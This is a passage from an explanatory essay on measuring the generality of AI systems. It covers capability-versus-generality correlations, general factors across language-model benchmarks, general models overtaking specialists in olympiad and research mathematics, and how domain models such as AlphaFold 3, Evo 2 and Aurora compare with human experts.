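Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to results from people, rats, apes, monkeys and AI systems. The table gives some of the correlations they found between capability and normalised generality.

| Test | Who or what took it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.36 |
| Letter series | The same people and 12 programs | 0.32 |
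| Object recognition | Groups of people and macaques, and six neural networks | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.16 |
| Video games (the GVGAI competition) | 23 programs | 0.02 |
| Classifying flowers, difficulty judged by similar flowers | 419 programs | −0.32 |
| Classifying flowers, difficulty judged by a decision tree | The same 419 programs | 0.11 |

The maze result is the most solid. Participants had to find the route through a lattice that collects the most yellow dots, in 23 mazes whose difficulty depended on features such as size. With 496 people, the usual formula for the uncertainty of a correlation gives a range from −0.06 to 0.12 for the correlation between capability and generality, so the two were practically uncorrelated. About 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them followed a strategy,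 such as staying near the middle, that suited only certain mazes.

The maze data also show how this measure differs from the *g* factor, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The *g* factor describes a population and can't identify which members are generalists. In the mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in results, yet some individuals were very general.

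In a letter series, the solver continues a sequence or fills a gap. For example, a, c, e, g might continue with i. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured the difficulty of each series by the length and running time of the programs that can generate it. Among the 48 people, the more capable tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. The sample is small, so by the same formula the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.58.

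Two of the letter-series programs, "repdiff" and "alternate", are very small specialists that combine high capability with low generality. Both look for arithmetic progressions, meaning letters that advance by regular steps. They scored between 11 and 12 on capability because they solved some difficult series that follow this kind of pattern. But they failed on simple series with other patterns, and their generality was lower than most people's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot repdiff beside one participant who was less capable but more general. MagicHaskeller, which writes programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was close to the typical person on both measures.

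Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against reading the correlation of 0.92 for object recognition as strong evidence that the two measures rise together. Participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The pictures covered only a small range of difficulty. A group that does well on such a test fails mainly on the hardest pictures, so its curve drops steeply there and its generality comes out high. The experimental setting could have produced the correlation on its own. The data also pool 1,472 anonymous people into one result and five macaques into another, which leaves eight points.

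One finding from the object test doesn't depend on the correlation. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on the easiest pictures, and none of the neural networks did so consistently. The networks were from the late 2010s, so the comparison is out of date, but it shows a kind of failure that an average score would hide.

Spearman's law of diminishing returns, a hypothesis from psychology, holds that *g* is weaker among abler people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues checked whether generality similarly falls as capability rises in their own measures, and found no real sign of it except in one analysis of the flower programs. That seems a fair reading of the table. But it doesn't mean that capability brings generality, because outside object recognition the positive correlations are modest and several are close to zero. The stronger correlation in object recognition may be due to the test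 itself.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had found much the same in 2018 with the earlier formula. The correlation between ability and generality was −0.16 for AI methods on Atari games and −0.03 for the programs in the GVGAI competition. When they used evenness of scores instead of generality, the correlations became −0.68 and −0.84. So for the same systems and games, whether more able systems appear much narrower or hardly narrower at all depends on how breadth is defined.

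### Whether language models change level or shape

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *CurveShift* to ask whether newer language models have only moved the whole difficulty curve to the right or have also changed its shape. A move to the right raises capability without changing the spread, while extra success at the hard end alone would stretch the curve out.

The evaluation group METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, AI systems' success on METR's tasks of 15 to 60 minutes was rising by 6 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by 37 points a year, while success on tasks of under a minute stopped rising. A statistical model in which each system has a single ability, and that ability rises over time, predicts nearly the same apparent shift toward harder tasks, with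 a gain of 39 points a year on the 15-to-60-minute tasks. Success on the shortest tasks stopped rising because it was already close to 100%. Only on tasks of more than four hours did success rise clearly faster than predicted, by 21 points a year instead of 13.

Part of that remainder could come from better software around the models, such as the tools that let them act as agents. Meng and colleagues therefore examined 66 models that had answered 1,055 competitive programming problems without such tools. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used those estimates to predict its results on the hard ones. The newer models solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted rate of about 18%.

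This gain in shape is real for the models studied, but it is much smaller than the rise in level and varies by developer. Without OpenAI's models, the estimated gain is only a third as large. The result also concerns difficulty within programming, so it doesn't show whether a model's scores in different subjects rise together. Within programming, though, a single number captures most of the change from older models to newer ones.

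### The choice of difficulty scale

All of these results depend on the scale of difficulty. Capability is an area, so the distances between difficulties matter as well as their order. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5, and another solves everything up to 4 and half of the problems from 4 to 8. Their capabilities are 5 and 6. Compressing the part of the scale from 5 to 8 so that it runs from 5 to 5.5 keeps every problem in the same order, but it lowers the second agent's capability to 4.75, below the first agent's. Averages of the level numbers in the DeepMind grid also depend on how the levels are spaced.

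The flower programs show this with real data. Each assigned 150 irises to three species using four measurements of their petals and sepals. On the first scale, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On the second, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many questions to classify it. Switching from the first scale to the second changed the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable program was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant on the second, while the most general changed from a type of decision tree to a support vector machine. Even the −0.32 figure is hard to interpret, because the points form a U shape, which a single correlation describes badly.

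For many tests, no obvious property of the problems determines how hard they are. Researchers can then estimate difficulty from how many agents fail, but this makes one agent's score depend on the others. Anyone can copy a program, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding several copies of a very odd specialist to the population makes its specialty look easy and the normal agents look odd. They recommend basing the difficulty scale on the problems themselves wherever possible, and using a test that runs from problems every agent can solve to problems none can.

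### Generality within one family of tests

Each correlation in the table comes from one family of tests, so the correlations are limited evidence about the grid. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the measure checks whether an agent covers the easy problems and doesn't capture performance in wildly different areas. A chess program that solved every problem up to some difficulty, and none beyond it, would have perfect generality on a chess test, but the DeepMind grid would still correctly classify it as Narrow.

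The experiments also test only skills that the agents already have, whereas the General column requires the ability to learn new ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think their method could extend to learning, but difficulty would then become a network of dependencies, because some skills require others. For example, an animal has to recognise food before it can find any.

Measuring the correlation between the grid's axes would require a single scale of difficulty for tasks as different as chess, translation, predicting protein structures and consoling a friend. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal scale may be possible, and the one they used for letter series is a candidate. On such a scale, AlphaFold would probably look like a more extreme version of repdiff, succeeding on some of the hardest problems and failing on nearly all the easy ones. But when Romero and colleagues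 tried to fit a common human scale, they found that one step meant very different things for different abilities. Difficulty for a person is also a poor guide to difficulty for a machine. Nobody has built a scale that solves both problems, so the correlation between performance and generality across all cognitive work is still unknown.

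## Whether generalists catch up with specialists

Developers test almost every new language model on many of the same benchmarks, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. The *g* factor is meant to explain the same pattern in people. Among language models, then, skill and range seem to rise together. But AlphaFold can't take these benchmarks, so to compare specialists with general models, we need tasks that both can do.

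### One factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers look for a general factor by making a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns so that every benchmark counts equally, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, called the first principal component. If it accounts for 90% of the variance in the table, one number per model reproduces most of the differences between models.

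*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half the scores were missing, because developers stop running old tests and seldom run new tests on old models. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, a single component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores, compared with typically 40 to 60% for human mental tests.

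*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used more consistent data, from a leaderboard whose operator runs every model under the same conditions. In July 2026, the leaderboard had scores on all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. An older and much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found a weaker but still dominant factor.

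| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, core benchmarks | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, with a harder knowledge test added | 9 | 6 | 62% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because short lists of benchmarks inflate them. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be r + (1 − r)/K. Zhu's benchmarks have a mean correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, close to the actual figure. Five benchmarks with the same correlation would give 83%, and even five unrelated ones would give 20%. The share also depends on which tests are included. Adding the sixth benchmark, whose scores barely correlate with the programming scores (0.04), lowers Krakauer's share to 62%, though only nine models took all six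 tests.

The number of smaller factors beneath the general one depends largely on the rule for keeping them. Zhu notes that Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three factors among 29 models in 2023, while Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 models with a looser rule. Zhu's own stricter rule kept only one. But the smaller factors still carry some information. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work, and when Zhu predicted each of them from the other eleven, a simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted less well.

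### How much of the factor is age and size

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores will correlate strongly in a sample that spans several years, even if the strengths of models released in the same month are unrelated. Krakauer removed this trend by predicting each score from the model's release date, then analysed what was left. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

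Zhu made the same correction and found that the factor's share of the *common* variance, the part that benchmarks have in common, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

Ilić and Gignac's factor is also related to model size. Zhu reports a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. When Ryan Kearns corrected the scores on another leaderboard for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So some of the general factor exists because some models are newer and bigger, but much of it remains after either correction.

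The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers taking different technical paths. That may be right, but each period has only seven models with complete scores, and a statistical test found no second factor in either period.

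Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer interpreted this as a sign of trade-offs, such as gaining knowledge at the expense of programming. Arithmetic alone would produce that average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The positive correlation that remains between competition mathematics and graduate science may still be meaningful, but the negative correlations aren't evidence that improving one skill damages another.

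A strong general factor also doesn't show that models are good at everything, because a weakness all models share creates no differences between them. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor among 156 models and then gave ten recent ones adapted versions of three psychological tests. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain any. Several models scored near zero on the hard version when they saw the boxes only as a picture, even with a full record of their earlier moves. Eleven people averaged 0.88 out of 1 without that record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information.

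### Why these samples can't place AlphaFold

AlphaFold appears in none of these tables because it can't meet the method's requirements. Zhu, for instance, required scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks, and a program that only takes amino acid sequences can't answer a law question or fix a bug. A factor study therefore describes how systems meant to be broad differ from one another.

Adding specialists wouldn't solve the problem, because the correlation would depend on how many were added. Suppose 19 language models average 60 on a language test, with a standard deviation of 20, and all score zero on predicting protein structures. Adding one AlphaFold-like program that scores zero on language and 100 on proteins produces a correlation of −0.56 between the two tests, due entirely to that program. Adding 19 such programs makes it −0.90. Neither number is the true relation between language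 and protein skills, because there is no natural population of AI systems to sample from.

The language models aren't independent subjects either. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers design each one to improve on its predecessors and tune it for the benchmarks. People who take a mental test have far less training material in common. The general factor is good evidence that today's broad models improve on many text tasks together, but finding out whether they overtake specialists requires looking at individual tasks.

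### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics has the clearest record of general models catching up. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two of Google DeepMind's specialist systems together scored 28 of 42 points, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one.

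AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and trains on the proofs that pass. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). AlphaProof trained on millions of problems before the contest and on variations of the contest problems during it. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

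A year later, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Unlike the public version of Gemini, it had received extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to consult, and tips for olympiad problems from DeepMind, so the comparison is between a specialist and a generalist specially prepared for mathematics.

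The gain in score is also smaller than "silver to gold" suggests. In 2024, 58 of the 609 contestants scored 29 or more, so the 2024 system's 28 points put it at about the 90th percentile. Gold medals go to roughly the top 8%, so the 2025 result was at about the 92nd percentile or above. Measured against olympiad contestants, both systems would be rated Expert in the DeepMind grid. The bigger change was that the general model took hours instead of days and didn't need the problems translated for it.

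In 2026 AI systems moved from contest problems to research, and some of those systems were more clearly general than others.

| Date | Result | System | How general it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | A general-purpose reasoning model |
| September 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model | Used on several unrelated mathematical problems |
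| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | A general assistant with an expert partner |

The unit distance result is the strongest evidence for generalists. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) says the model that disproved this was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no special software for searching through proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise calls it a language model trained for general reasoning. The model's argument used algebraic number theory, a field that most geometers hadn't expected to help. This suggests one way breadth could be useful, though here the breadth was all within mathematics.

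The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had set the same model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, so the company hadn't built it for fluid equations. But working on several mathematical problems isn't enough to put a system in the General column. Willison also describes a rival effort by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who spent almost a year on related problems with the commercial tools Claude and Codex before making a breakthrough in August.

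Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Claude is as general as any AI system the public can buy, but it worked with a professional mathematician, so the result can't be used to grade Claude alone.

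General models have now far surpassed AlphaProof's 2024 result. They also adopted part of its method, since the 2026 proofs of Navier–Stokes and Riemann both rely on Lean to check the argument. Williams suggests that this ability may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, a general model could be world-class at mathematics but mediocre at planning a wedding.

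### Finance, chess and weather

In 2023, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues described BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of text that was slightly more than half financial. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On ConvFinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was still slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents.

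Specialist chess engines were still far ahead of general models in August 2025, when several general models played each other in a public tournament. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player with an Elo rating above 2,800, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player. A player rated 1,600 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 10,000 games, and the engines are stronger than Carlsen. His estimate shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026, but those models would have had to improve enormously to catch up with the engines. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that writing a program that plays much better than Carlsen is no longer especially hard. A general model that writes programs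 might therefore do better by building an engine than by choosing the moves itself.

General-purpose AI systems do not yet seriously compete with specialists in weather forecasting. DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). It competes with other weather models and human forecasters. A chatbot can fetch or explain a forecast, but calculating where a storm will go is a different task.

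### Why general models caught up in some fields

Whether the work consists of text partly explains where general models beat specialists. General models win in mathematics and finance, where people write down most of what they know, and specialists win in weather forecasting, where the input is physical measurements. AlphaFold 2 also depends on specialised input, since it compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. Chess fits this explanation less well, because people have recorded millions of games in a notation that language models can read, yet language models still weren't strong players in 2025.

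The strength of chess and Go programs comes largely from search, as KataGo's ratings at different search budgets show. These programs also have a perfect simulator, because the rules determine the position after each move and who wins, so they can practise against themselves as much as their owners can afford. A language model that picks a move from the text of the game so far has neither search nor a simulator.

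Mathematics has something close to a simulator in Lean, which can check whether a system's proof is correct. AlphaProof used it first, but general models can also train on problems with checkable answers and try many arguments in parallel, as the 2025 version of Gemini did. This suggests that the chess result reflects a lack of effort more than a limit on general models. Good chess engines are already free, so there is little reason to spend a lot of money teaching a chatbot to play.

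A specialist can still be worth using after a generalist has matched it, because it may cost less to run. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. That much computation is reasonable for a 90-year-old problem, but for a task that a company runs a million times a day, a small specialist with the same accuracy would be the better choice. The grid would put the two in the same row because it grades performance without regard to cost.

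### Breadth or more computing power

None of these comparisons shows that general models won *because* they were general. GPT-4 differed from BloombergGPT in much more than the range of its training text, and OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or training data. The 2025 Gemini model was a year newer than AlphaProof and used a different method. In both cases the general model may have had far more computing power, and a specialist with the same resources might have stayed ahead.

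In a fair test, researchers would train two copies of the same network with the same computing power, one only on the target task and the other on a wide mixture that includes it. If the second did better on the target task, breadth itself would have helped. The researchers would also have to decide whether both copies get the same number of examples of the target task or the same number of examples overall, because the two designs test different things.

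A theorem in the paper by Dhar and colleagues gives an upper limit for the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. For a model trained on m examples of one task, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. A model that learns n tasks with m examples of each has nm examples in all, which lowers the limit by a factor of √n. With 100 tasks, the limit is a tenth of the limit for one task.

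Dhar and colleagues take this as support for training and testing models broadly. But a specialist with nm examples of its own task would get the same improvement, and all its examples would be relevant. The theorem supports breadth mainly when examples of the target task are scarce. It also limits only the model's *average* error over all the tasks, so a model could have a low average error and still do poorly on the one task somebody needs.

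Scarce training data may explain part of the pattern. Olympiad problems with full solutions are few, and research mathematics has even fewer examples of any particular kind of proof, so skills from programming or other branches of mathematics could help a great deal. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs and gains little from training on legal text. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways.

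### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field should stop aiming for generality. Like *The Relativity of AGI*, they argue that people aren't general either, and they add that we seldom notice what we can't do. For example, they say Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people.

They offer several reasons why specialists should win. The simplest is that resources are finite, so a system that spends its whole capacity on one task can go further at it than a system that has to cover many. A system that divided its energy among infinitely many tasks would have none left for any of them. They also point to "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a model worse at another because the two compete for the same parameters. Their main example of success is AlphaFold, and they argue that the AI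 that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry.

The argument from finite resources is correct about infinitely many tasks, but no developer is trying to build a system for those. On a finite list, whether a generalist catches up depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they have a similar structure, so negative transfer needs to be measured case by case. AlphaFold's victory in 2020 doesn't settle whether generalists can catch up, because it competed against other protein specialists and not against a general system with the same resources.

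One of their claims is hard to test. They say a general system won't match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each question to a suitable part of its network. Many large language models do work this way. But if a single model that handles both proteins and laundry counts as evidence for specialisation whenever its network is divided into specialised parts, almost no result could count against the claim. Someone placing systems in a grid of capabilities would class such a model as a generalist.

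Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They consider the DeepMind grid's idea of AGI infeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform so many tasks at that level without adapting to them first.

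That objection seems too strong, because the grid's General column covers a wide range of tasks, not an unlimited one, and already includes the ability to learn new skills. The proposal's own target is hardly narrower, since a system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would be general in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it had to specialise for each task in turn. The useful part of the proposal is its emphasis on learning speed, though speed means little unless the compute budget is fixed. AlphaZero, for example, mastered shogi quickly but used a great deal of compute to do so.

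### The reply from those who back general models

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, answered an earlier version of this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which would have to cope with every possible environment. On this view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, and as with the no-free-lunch theorems, we can infer little about the work people care about from a limit that covers all possible problems.

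A more practical reply is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. If general models are the best way to use that power, they should keep taking over specialists' tasks. OpenAI made a similar prediction when it announced the unit distance result, arguing that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields will also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine.

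Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but say it concerns how much human knowledge developers build into a system, not how narrowly the system focuses. They argue that developers may soon need to know very little about proteins to build a system that predicts their structures, but that the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. AlphaZero supports this view, since it used almost no human knowledge of chess and its chess network only played chess. The mathematics results count against it, because AlphaProof also learned mostly from its own practice and concentrated on mathematics, yet general models overtook it within about a year.

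So far, generalists have taken over specialists' work on tasks that depend on written knowledge and reasoning. They haven't yet done so for predicting protein structures or storm tracks, where a general model would first need the right data and a way to take it in. DeepMind is pursuing both approaches. After the 2025 olympiad, Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and that they expected the most valuable tools to combine a general model's fluency with formally checked reasoning.

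## Models that span a whole domain

In some fields where general models haven't caught up, specialist models have become broader. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and drug molecules as well as proteins. Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations and generates new DNA sequences. Aurora forecasts weather, air pollution and ocean waves. Models like these, which cover many tasks within one field and almost none outside it, fit the Levels of AGI grid worst.

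To place one of these models, we would list its tasks, find people who do each one, assign the model a level on each task, and choose a column. Choosing the column is the easiest step. All three models go in the Narrow column because none can do the wide range of non-physical tasks that the General column requires.

### AlphaFold 3 and its uneven results

AlphaFold 3 takes the sequences of proteins, DNA and RNA, plus a text code for each small molecule, and predicts the position of every atom in the combined structure. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results, using none released after September 2021. The network starts with atoms in random positions and repeatedly corrects them. This method tends to produce tidy shapes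 for parts of a protein that are actually floppy. To counter that, the researchers also trained it on predictions from an older AlphaFold, which represents such parts as long, loose loops.

Its tasks are easy to list because the researchers tested each type of molecule separately. In all but one category, it clearly beat programs built only for that category. Finding people to compare it with is harder.

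AlphaFold 3 was tested on small molecules using PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins that each have a small molecule attached. A prediction succeeds if it places the molecule within about 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 succeeded far more often than Vina, a standard program for fitting drugs into proteins, even though Vina received information from the solved structure that a chemist working on a new drug wouldn't have. The test included no chemists, so we can't use it to rank AlphaFold 3 against skilled adults.

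There is a human comparison for RNA. On RNA targets from CASP15, the 2022 round of the prediction contest, AlphaFold 3 did better on average than the best AI entry but worse than the best entry that had help from human experts, so it isn't Superhuman at RNA. It could be Competent, Expert or Exceptional, because Abramson and colleagues compared it only with leading entries, not the whole field. They also had too few targets to report significance tests.

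AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures more accurately than its predecessor, both for single chains and for complexes of several chains. It improved markedly on antibodies attached to their targets, but this took a lot of computing. AlphaFold 3 normally makes 25 candidate structures and picks the one with the highest confidence score. For antibodies, the researchers had it make 5,000, and accuracy was still rising with the number of runs. As with a Go program, the grade should state how much computing was used.

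| Task | Nearest human competitor | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | CASP teams with other software | Superhuman, if AlphaFold 2's grade stands |
| Complexes of several proteins | One laboratory's entry at CASP16 | About equal to that laboratory, but no percentile |
| RNA | Best expert-assisted entry at CASP15 | Below Superhuman, otherwise unknown |
| Small molecules attached to proteins | None, only programs | None |
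| Sugars attached to proteins | None | None |

Grading the whole system by the first row would mislead anyone working on the others. AlphaFold 3 placed single sugars correctly in 46% of cases and longer sugar chains in 42%. In 4.4% of its PoseBusters predictions, it built part of a molecule as its mirror image, although the input contained the correct form. It also predicts one fixed shape for proteins that move. Cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closed when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

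Some of this unevenness reflects a choice by the developers. During training, some of the network's abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving. The developers changed how often each kind of example appeared and chose the version of the network with the best weighted average of scores. If they had given RNA more weight, they might have released a network that was better at RNA and worse at something else. Grading a domain-spanning model by its average score also involves weights, which may differ from the ones its developers used.

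### Evo 2 and tasks that nobody performs

Evo 2 treats DNA as text in a four-letter alphabet. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter, using 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The full version has 40 billion parameters and can take in a million letters at once.

The researchers judge a mutation by comparing the probability Evo 2 assigns to the sequence with and without it. If the mutation makes the sequence much less probable, it is likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes, leaving few like them in the training data. Evo 2's training data included only one human genome and no mutations labelled as harmful or harmless.

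Evo 2's ranking depends on the type of mutation. One test used ClinVar, a public archive of human genetic variants and their medical significance. For single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, the two sizes of Evo 2 came fourth and fifth, behind three more specialised models. For insertions, deletions and other larger changes in protein-coding DNA, which two of those three models can't score, Evo 2 came first. It also came first for mutations outside the protein-coding regions.

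These rankings compare programs with each other, but the grid's levels require a comparison with people. Nobody can estimate how much damage a change would do just by looking at a few thousand letters of DNA. Geneticists instead classify mutations using evidence such as family histories, laboratory tests and how common a mutation is. ClinVar's labels come from these judgements, so even a perfect score on the ClinVar test would only show that a program agrees with the specialists.

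Some of the other tests could have a human baseline. For BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Brixi and colleagues used laboratory measurements of the effects of 3,893 mutations. Geneticists who hadn't seen the measurements could try to predict them, and Evo 2 could then be given a percentile based on their scores. The researchers compared Evo 2 only with other programs.

Morris and colleagues count any skill people lack as superhuman by definition. Under that rule, Evo 2 and the three models that beat it on single-letter changes would all get the same level, which wouldn't help a geneticist choose among them.

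Even this rule doesn't give Evo 2 a level across its whole field. The researchers left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data so that the model wouldn't help anyone design dangerous ones. As they intended, its predictions for human virus proteins didn't correlate with laboratory measurements and were no better than a person guessing.

Evo 2's other main task is writing DNA. The researchers gave it the start of a small bacterium's genome and had it continue for about 600,000 letters. Nearly 70% of the resulting genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the first Evo. When it continued a yeast chromosome, the genes were sparser than in real yeast. These tests show how closely the output resembles natural genomes, but not whether a cell could live on it. There is also no obvious human baseline, since biologists who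 build genomes usually start from natural ones.

The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), adds laboratory confirmation of some designed DNA. By then Google DeepMind had trained a strong rival, AlphaGenome, on human and mouse DNA. Nature Asia's *ゲノミクス:AlphaGenomeはDNA変異の影響を予測する* (2026) reports that AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 human genetic signals at once, such as how active a gene is, and matched or beat the best existing models on 25 of 26 tests of mutation effects. AlphaGenome covers two species while Evo 2 covers thousands, but it predicts many signals that Evo 2 doesn't predict directly, so saying which model is broader would again require weights.

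### Aurora and the versions made from it

Aurora is the only one of the three whose main competition was human experts, at least for one task. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) first trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data to predict conditions six hours ahead. This took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned separate versions, training each further for a particular job. In the table, a target is one quantity, such as ozone at a given height, at one forecast time.

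| Version | Competitor | Targets on which Aurora did as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality, 5 days ahead | Simulation of atmospheric chemistry | 74% |
| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | Simulation of waves | 86% |
| Detailed weather, 10 days ahead | Simulation of the atmosphere | 92% |
| Paths of tropical cyclones, 5 days ahead | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% |

Teams of forecasters produce official cyclone forecasts by studying the output of many models and then deciding where the storm will probably go. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, Aurora's errors were 6% smaller than the official ones a day ahead and 20 to 25% smaller at two to five days. The comparison covered all the world's tropical cyclones in 2022 and 2023. The baseline is realistic because the forecasters used all their normal tools, and their centres include many of the best in the world. Aurora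 therefore has about as good a claim to Level 5 for cyclone paths in those years as AlphaFold 2 had for proteins in 2020.

That grade wouldn't carry over to cyclone forecasting in general, because forecasters also have to predict wind strength. Aurora's cyclone version divides the globe into squares about 28 kilometres across. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain that AI models trained on data this coarse tend to underestimate a storm's peak winds.

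For the other three jobs, Aurora was compared with simulations rather than people, so there is no percentile. Despite the 74% for air quality, Aurora did worse than the simulation on ozone in the very high atmosphere and on twelve-hour forecasts of all the gases near the ground. Both were scored against values from the European service that runs the simulation, which produces those values by combining its model with observations. Aurora also trained on these values, so the test can't show whether it would correct the service's own mistakes. Bodnar and colleagues estimate that Aurora runs about 50,000 times as fast as the simulation.

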